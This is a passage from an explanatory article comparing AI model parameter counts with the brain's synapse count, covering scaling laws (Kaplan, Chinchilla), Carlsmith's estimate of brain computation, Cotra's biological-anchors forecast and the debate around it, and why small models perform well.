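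In January 2023 an interviewer from the newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman about these posts. As Futurism reported, he called the 100 trillion figure "complete bullshit" and said he did not know where the rumours came from. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its number of parameters, a first for the series. The Decoder noted a report by the news site Semafor that the model had 1 trillion, and another report gave 1.76 trillion. Altman had denied the rumoured figure of 100 trillion, and arithmetic supports him. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With that much compute, a dense model of 100 trillion parameters could have been trained on only about 33 billion tokens, a ninth of GPT-3's total, and would almost certainly have been worse than a much smaller model.

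### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues set out to find the best size for a given compute budget. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
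- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. Loss fell as models grew, then rose again, so each budget had a clear best size.
- They fitted the formula for loss given above to all the runs and calculated the best size from it.

DeepMind estimated in three ways how the best model size grew with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. It calculated that the best size for the compute it had spent on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters.

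They then tested the prediction by building Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that read 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and read more than four times as much text, so training it took about the same compute. The main comparison used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 academic subjects:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
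| Random guessing | | | 25.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% |
| Human experts | | | 89.8% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and lost on four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of 62 tasks, it scored 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4. It also narrowly beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on several tests of common sense. In 2021 a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early.

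The evidence is limited because DeepMind compared only two models at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and also slightly changed the training algorithm and the mix of text between them. But Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and no extra compute, was too large to dismiss easily. Other companies soon trained their models on much more text.

The reasons Kaplan and colleagues went wrong matter to anyone extrapolating to 100 trillion parameters. Most of their models were small, many with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues add that Kaplan's team used the same schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments, however long the run was. Shorter runs ended before the schedule had finished, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

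*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a different explanation. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. This hardly matters for GPT-3, where the table has only about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion parameters. But in one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers and lists of 128 numbers, the table had 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network about 0.4 million. Leaving out the table makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best size appears to rise more steeply with compute. When the researchers simulated small models with Chinchilla's loss formula and counted parameters as Kaplan had, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

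A rule that was roughly right for models of a few million parameters became misleading at 175 billion. The Chinchilla rule could fail in the same way, because the largest model used to test it, Chinchilla, was more than a thousand times smaller than a brain-sized one. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, so they may have overestimated that size. If their third estimate of the exponent, 0.46, holds, a model with 100 trillion parameters would be the best use of compute only at about 10^31 FLOP, ten times the figure in the cost table.

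### Trillions in total, billions in use

Since 2023, model sizes have been easiest to track in open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and count them. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was dense and had 405 billion parameters, fewer than PaLM had two years earlier. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

Most of the larger open models use mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion and uses 32 billion. The table shows how the total number of parameters and the number used for each token diverged.

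| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 117 million | 117 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 405 billion |
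| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion |

Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active parameters. The gap between Kimi K2 and the brain is a factor of 100 if total parameters are compared with synapses, and about 3,100 if active parameters are, whereas GPT-3's gap was 571. Measured by active parameters, open models moved further from the brain over five years.

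The leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing model sizes, so outsiders have to guess from prices, speed and leaks. Musk is an exception. He said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, though these aren't published specifications. If he is right, Grok 5 would still have only about a seventeenth as many parameters as the usual synapse count of 100 trillion. Shapiro's slower projection, in which sizes doubled every year, put the largest models at 25.6 trillion parameters in 2025 and 51.2 trillion in 2026. His faster one put them at 410 trillion in 2025, well past the synapse count.

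The allocation rules help explain the shortfall. Under Kaplan's rule, the best size for a dense model trained with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about 38 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would be the square root of 5 × 10^26 ÷ 120, or about 2 trillion. Grok 4 is an imperfect test, because xAI spent a large share of the compute on a later stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. Even so, Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters are much closer to the Chinchilla figure.

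It might now be feasible to train a brain-sized mixture-of-experts model. If, like Kimi K2, it used about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, 3.2 trillion would be active at a time. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 took. But each expert would see only a small part of the text, so the shortage of text in the earlier calculation would still be a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite evidence that the computational advantage of this design shrinks as models grow.

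Memory is another obstacle. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. The graphics processors that trained Megatron-Turing NLG had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take about 2,500 of them just to run the trained model.

### Small models overtake GPT-3

While the largest models grew slowly, the number of parameters needed to match GPT-3 fell quickly. Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with 40 per cent of its parameters, although DeepMind used nearly twice as much compute to train it. In February 2023 Meta reported that a LLaMA model with about a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters (13 billion) outperformed it on most benchmarks. Meta trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's total.

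The number of parameters needed for a given score kept falling. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in April 2024, scored about 67 per cent on MMLU, as high as Chinchilla. In September 2024 Alibaba reported 47.5 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, a little above GPT-3's 43.9 per cent. A model 350 times smaller than GPT-3 could therefore match it on this test, and 100 trillion parameters is 200,000 times more than a model needs to reach GPT-3's score.

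The comparison overstates the small models' abilities. Their training text is more recent and more likely to contain the test questions or close copies of them, and developers choose text that suits exams. MMLU is also multiple choice, with four options per question, so a model can do well by recognising the right answer. Recalling facts without options is harder for a small model. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, half a billion parameters hold about 225 megabytes, compared with 79 gigabytes for GPT-3.

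Chinchilla's results fit this limit. It beat GPT-3 by nearly 24 points on MMLU, but on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that aren't multiple choice, it scored 72.3 per cent against GPT-3's 71.2 when both models saw 64 examples first. More text and better training made up for a smaller network on tests of reading and reasoning but helped much less with knowledge of obscure facts, so parameter count is still some guide to how much a model can know.

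Developers have kept shrinking models beyond what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, and their rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a small model on far more text than the rule suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter. This took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total, for a model less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size.

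Parameter count was a good summary of a model between 2018 and 2020, when designs were alike and the largest models were trained on similar amounts of text. By 2024 it left out most of what distinguished models: the amount and quality of the text, the share of parameters in use, and the training after the text-prediction stage. Soon after GPT-4's release, Altman said parameter counts might continue to rise but the focus should be on what models can do, The Decoder reported. He suggested that future systems might consist of several smaller models working together. OpenAI's rivals also stopped publishing the figure for their best models, and researchers who track progress, such as those at Epoch AI, now compare models mainly by training compute and test scores.

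## How does the comparison relate to estimates of the brain's computation?

In 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, compared computers with brains by computing power, as Moravec had. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to run to match a brain. Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, a method known as biological anchors.

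### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can. He did not look for a number "equivalent" to the brain, because he doubted that this has one clear meaning. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals", but an engineer could work out a number of bricks that would certainly do the same job, though the smallest sufficient number might be much lower.

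Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, and each pulse reaches the synapses along its axon. Together the synapses therefore receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving cell takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough for the simplest models, and the rest is an allowance for complications.
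4. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 pulses a second and 10 FLOP per signal. Their product is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate.

A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling would add little.

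Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is under 10 per cent. The brain would need roughly 10^21 FLOP/s if every neuron required a deep network like the one that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate a single cell. Carlsmith found the arguments for figures below his range more persuasive than those for figures above it, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

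Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts but warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. One of them, Adam Marblestone, thought it would be "very strange" for a synapse to do thousands of FLOP per signal, partly because it contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random, according to notes in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*.

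Estimates of the computation required are much higher for copying the brain's workings than for only matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s for a simulation of firing neurons, 10^22 for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the hardware to run a program as capable as a brain cost about $100,000 in 2020. That was the price of ten V100s, a common AI chip of the time that performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 400 times as many FLOP/s as the estimate requires. But nobody had such a program, and training one takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses 10^10 FLOP to classify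 a picture and took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### GPT-3's speed in the same units

GPT-3 performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A person reads about three tokens a second. At that speed, GPT-3 would perform about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation.

This is the same factor of a thousand that Hinton got by dividing synapses by parameters, and it is tempting to treat the two as separate measurements that agree. They are not separate, because Carlsmith's estimate starts from the synapse count. The relationship is:

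brain's FLOP/s ÷ GPT-3's FLOP/s = (synapses ÷ parameters) × (FLOP/s per synapse ÷ FLOP/s per parameter)

At a reading speed of three tokens per second, GPT-3 performs six FLOP/s per parameter, two for each token. The middle of Carlsmith's ranges gives about three FLOP/s per synapse, or half as much. If the brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses, it has about 1,700 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, and its estimated computation is close to 1,000 times GPT-3's. If the synapse count is wrong by a factor of five, both ratios are wrong by that factor, so they still agree to within a factor of about two.

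Only the last bracket adds new information, and it is very uncertain. Carlsmith's ranges allow anything from 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse, so the bracket could be anywhere from 0.02 to 17. The two ratios agree because the middle of the FLOP/s range happens to be near the figure for GPT-3.

Carlsmith also tried a method that relies less on counting synapses, scaling up from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do. Moravec had estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the work of 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more than that. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more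 accurately need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. The full range of results, from 10^12 to 10^20, is too wide to confirm or refute a ratio of a thousand.

### Storage

Carlsmith called his focus on FLOP/s a key limitation, because memory and the speed of moving data are just as necessary, and he believed they are often the bottleneck in AI and brain simulation. His figures assume that a computer has enough of both. He mentioned the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, so his program had to recreate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

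Estimates of the brain's computation leave out memory, which can require many more chips than the arithmetic does. Running GPT-3 at reading speed uses about 1 per cent of the arithmetic capacity of one V100 chip. But its parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes at least 11 chips. Ten V100s can do the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain, but storing 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would take 59 terabytes, the memory of more than 1,800 V100s.

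Comparing parameters with synapses is closer to comparing storage, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. For GPT-3, it makes little difference whether we compare storage or computation, since a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The difference is large for a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2's parameter count is a hundredth of the usual synapse count, but the model uses so few of its parameters for each token that at reading speed it performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly a five-thousandth of Carlsmith's figure.

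### Cotra's parameter count

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. It measures a model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, the computation the model performs while processing as much data as a person does in one second. This allows a fair comparison between a person and a model that reads thousands of words a second. GPT-3's figure is the 10^12 calculated above.

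Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. She added the factor of ten because she judged that the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain's. She then needed a parameter count, because larger networks need more training data, and derived it from the speed:

- Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input.
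- A model working at human speed would process about 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Cotra based this on how often synapses receive signals, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react.
- A parameter would therefore perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra thought the higher values likelier, because researchers would prefer models with fewer parameters, and settled on about 30.

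Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which Cotra described as slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the brain. Whether it is smaller depends on which synapse estimate is used. Her figure is in the middle of the range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that she and Carlsmith used, but it is about twice the Danish estimate and three times the usual 100 trillion.

Cotra's parameter estimate for a transformative model matches the brain's synapse count because the factors in the calculation nearly cancel. The calculation multiplies 3 × 10^14 synapses by about 3 FLOP/s per synapse to get the brain's speed, multiplies by 10 because artificial networks are less efficient, and divides by 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Cotra had reasons for each factor, and a different choice would have broken the match. But because the synapse count is an input,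 the match can't support the idea that a transformative model needs one parameter per synapse. Finnveden's finding that benchmark trends approach their ceiling near Cotra's parameter estimate supports the number but not the reasoning behind it.

### From parameters to training compute

People who cited the simple ratio usually stopped at the size of the model. Cotra went on to ask how much experience a model of that size would need. Her formula is

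training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience the model needs, which Cotra estimated at about 1,700 × P^0.8.

For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^14 stretches. If each lasts 32 seconds, the model needs 2 × 10^16 seconds of experience. At 10^16 FLOP per second, training takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this horizon was 10^31, about 20 times lower. For a dense model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the later Chinchilla rule gives almost exactly her median.

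The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and split that range into short, medium and long horizons with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently GPT-3 learned. It had read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She concluded that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably shaped that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so a training process might need equally long trials to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one.

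She also listed ways around this. People can reward a model at once for behaviour they expect to have good results later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to longer ones. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent, and more than four years if it is 20 per cent.

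A later Epoch AI investigation, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use horizon length in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. This is because it is hard to measure horizons accurately and to account for techniques that save compute, such as training a model on easier material first.

Cotra added three other anchors. One starts from the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, and another from the computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved. She put the second at 10^41 FLOP by assuming that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, and that the average one was a tiny worm whose brain performed 10^4 FLOP/s. The third assumes a model that performs as many FLOP/s as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The table shows her median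 for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Compute ÷ GPT-3's | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 32,000 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 32 million | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10 billion | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 320 trillion | 15% |
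| Evolution | 10^41 | 3 × 10^17 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

### A third of a lifetime

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to peak productivity, which takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third as much.

At a person's reading speed, GPT-3 thus uses a thousandth of the brain's computation per second, but training it took about a third of the computation a brain does in a lifetime. The second fraction is larger partly because GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 10^11 seconds to read, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years without a break. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Multiplying a thousandth by 100 and by three gives 0.3.

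Anyone who took 10^24 FLOP as the requirement would have concluded in 2020 that human-level AI was one modest enlargement away. Cotra thought that very unlikely and moved the anchor upwards, for four reasons:

- **Data:** current methods need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar had trained for 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota for 200, and neither was anywhere near transformative.
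- **Size:** if artificial networks need ten times the brain's speed, they also have more parameters and so need more data. One order of magnitude in speed therefore adds about two in training compute.
- **Technology and nature:** Cotra compared a brain's speed to the energy a living thing uses, and its lifetime computation to the energy needed to build it. By a rough survey that her colleague Paul Christiano had made, human inventions are usually 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts at the first, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse at the second.
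- **Inheritance:** babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn.

For these reasons, she raised the median by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She then considered what AI companies had already tried. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train and used about 10^23 FLOP. She reasoned that if slightly larger runs could have produced a transformative model, some rich company would probably have done it. She ruled out anything below 10^23 and assigned less probability to everything up to 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

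Later models have supported the adjustment. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 20 human lifetimes of brain computation and Grok 4's at about 500. Neither model changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, so the unadjusted anchor was far too low.

### Why Cotra's median was 2050

The simple ratio and Cotra's main anchors both use a brain-sized network, but the ratio suggested a date in the 2020s and Cotra arrived at about 2050. Nearly all of the difference comes from training. Under her medium horizon, a transformative model performs about 10,000 times as much computation per subjective second as GPT-3. It also needs about 3 × 10^18 seconds (100 billion years) of experience, 30 million times as much as GPT-3 had. Fridman's estimate, by contrast, allowed for no extra text.

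The forecast then combines three trends to estimate when somebody could afford the compute. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's yearly output.

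By a rough calculation, one per cent of American output in 2045 would be about $420 billion if the economy had grown by 3 per cent a year. A dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 10^17 in 2020, and better algorithms would make each FLOP do as much as about 1,000 did in 2020. Multiplying these figures gives 4 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 terms, just enough for the medium-horizon anchor. Her overall median came several years later, because she gave a quarter of the weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors and a further tenth to the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

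The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Under the same assumptions, $1 billion in 2025 would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough to train 100 trillion parameters on GPT-3's text. Cotra's model therefore matches Fridman's prediction that the cheapest brain-sized network was only a few years off, but it gives that network almost no chance of being transformative.

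In *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tested how much the date depends on such choices. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of output, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median only moved from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look robust, but some of his changes pushed the date earlier and others later, so they partly cancelled out. He also pointed out that the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, from 10^24 to 10^41, so they barely narrow the estimate.

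### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Much of the essay consists of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec. In 1988 he predicted strong AI for about 2010, and ten years later he had moved the date to the 2020s, so both forecasts put it two or three decades away.

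Yudkowsky's central argument is that the computation needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it. AI researchers will use computation differently from the brain, in a way they haven't discovered yet, so knowing how much the brain uses is little help in predicting when they will succeed. He noted that Cotra's method implied a computation requirement about ten trillion times higher than the estimate earlier forecasters had based on a single brain. Both estimates start from the same brain, so the gap between them comes from the assumptions the forecasters added.

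Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon already does, measures its diameter, and predicts that ships will reach space once they are as large as the moon. Ships were getting larger, and the trend could be extended, but size had nothing to do with reaching space.

The analogy is too harsh on Cotra, because scaling laws show that compute matters to AI. It fits the simple ratio of parameters to synapses better, because the brain's example is evidence only that its number of synapses can be enough, not that ability depends on reaching that number.

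Separately, Yudkowsky thought that Cotra's dates were too late. He based this on his own view of AI, not on a correction to her model, which he considered almost uninformative in either direction. He expected researchers to find a better approach long before anyone could afford to scale up the methods of 2020 as far as her model required.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She estimated when it would become affordable to create transformative AI through one enormous training run with 2020 methods. She did not claim that it would be created that way, and it will arrive sooner if researchers find a cheaper route. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised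 but still found the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

This defence supports the method better than the date. If 2020 methods and 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be enough, the year when that much computation becomes affordable is a rough latest date, provided the trends hold. But a latest date should not also be the median unless something else is likely to delay AI by about as much as new methods would speed it up. Cotra did think the model overestimated the probability of very early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and of late dates, because of new approaches.

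### Alexander's review in 2026

By 2026 forecasters could check some of Cotra's inputs. Alexander returned to her model that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, asking which part had failed. A median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him, since most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of the model and of Tom Davidson's 2023 update with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were close. Cotra's assumptions for 2025 imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 that year. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would make each FLOP about 30 per cent more effective every year. The measured figure was about 200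 per cent.

Cotra had based her figure mainly on the OpenAI study that Fridman also used in his price forecast. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a transformative task to be harder than progress on one well-defined test. Later research suggested the opposite, because methods at the frontier have much more room for improvement than methods for matching an old result on an easy task.

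She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. In a later discussion, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one participant defended her by saying that no other study of algorithmic progress existed. She had also cited a 2013 survey of six areas of computing, but it found similar or slower progress. Even if she had used the AlexNet study's rate of progress without reducing it, her figure would have been far below 200 per cent.

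Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (the amount of compute combined with the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The medium horizon requires 100 billion times GPT-3's compute. Reaching it would take 20 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 11 at 10.7-fold, which would be early in 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

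By the same arithmetic, the date depends little on the brain's exact speed. If Carlsmith's central estimate is ten times too low, the training requirement rises about a hundredfold, and the date comes two years later at the faster growth rate or three and a half years later at the slower one. Shapiro's parameter forecast was similarly insensitive to the exact figure for the brain.

Alexander thought the review partly vindicated both sides. AI had continued to improve through more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and the shift to a new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not happened. But Yudkowsky had been right that dates around 2050 were too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on one or two inputs she had barely studied, and Alexander now agreed. Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out that she gave some of those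 inputs single values without uncertainty ranges, which made the forecast overconfident.

The review tests how fast effective compute grew, but not how much is enough. Nobody has yet trained a model that everyone accepts as transformative, so 3 × 10^34 remains a guess, and a rate of progress measured on today's tasks might not apply to such a model. Alexander does argue that one anchor, the short horizon, has already failed, because by the time of the review AI systems could complete most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for one useful lesson in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She had suggested that training on short lessons might produce long-range abilities. If models trained largely to predict the next token can now work for hours, that is some evidence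 for a short horizon and a lower compute requirement.

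## Why do models far smaller than the brain do so well?

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Models with at most a hundredth as many parameters have since learned to do much of what people do with language. Chinchilla, for example, answered two-thirds of the MMLU exam questions correctly, though the usual estimate of the brain's synapse count is 1,400 times its parameter count.

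A joke post on LessWrong in 2023 proposed the bee as a unit of model size. The part of a honeybee's brain that handles learning about smells has about 140,000 neurons. Assuming 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure borrowed from the human cortex, it has about 1 billion synapses, so one bee equals 1 billion parameters. GPT-3 is then 175 bees, about the same as a hedgehog's forebrain, and a human neocortex is 140,000 bees. The animal figures are guesses, but GPT-3 can do things a hedgehog cannot, such as translate French.

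One commenter on the post thought that AI timelines depend heavily on parameter efficiency, meaning how much ability a network gets from each parameter or synapse. The commenter had been unsure how transformers compared with the brain, by several orders of magnitude in both directions, and now thought they were 10 to 100 times more efficient, at least with training as long as developers give them. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about brains and AI, replied with other explanations of why small models do so well. All the explanations have to account for language models being trained on far more text than people read.

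### How much more models read

BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, uses about 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens. The table compares this with two larger estimates of how much a person could read at three tokens a second.

| Amount of language | Tokens | GPT-3's text ÷ this | Llama 3.1's text ÷ this |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM's 100 million words | 130 million | 2,300 | 115,000 |
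| An hour of reading a day for 60 years | 240 million | 1,300 | 63,000 |
| Reading for 16 hours a day for 32 years | 2 billion | 150 | 7,400 |

Language models therefore get far more text for their size than people do. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens for each parameter, and Chinchilla had 20. A person who had read for 16 hours a day for 32 years would have 50,000 synapses for each token, and a child exposed to BabyLM's 100 million words would have about 770,000.

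People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. By one rough estimate, the senses send the brain 10^7 bits a second, which adds up to 10^16 bits over 32 years. That is about 40 times the size of Llama 3.1's training text, at 16 bits per token. If all of it counts as training data, people learn from more data than models like Llama 3.1 do.

Gwern Branwen (2024) argues against measuring experience in raw sensory bits in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he was still revising in 2026. He says that most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, and that the useful content of an image amounts to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. He adds that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often reason as well as anyone else. The example of blind people is good evidence against counting raw bits, because sight provides most of them. It is weaker evidence that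 experience beyond words hardly matters, since a blind child still hears, touches things and finds out what happens when she drops them.

### Hinton's change of mind

In 2020 Hinton used the ratio of synapses to parameters to show how much larger models had to become, but in 2023 he used it as evidence that models might learn better than people. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. In a remark that Branwen quotes, he suggested that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

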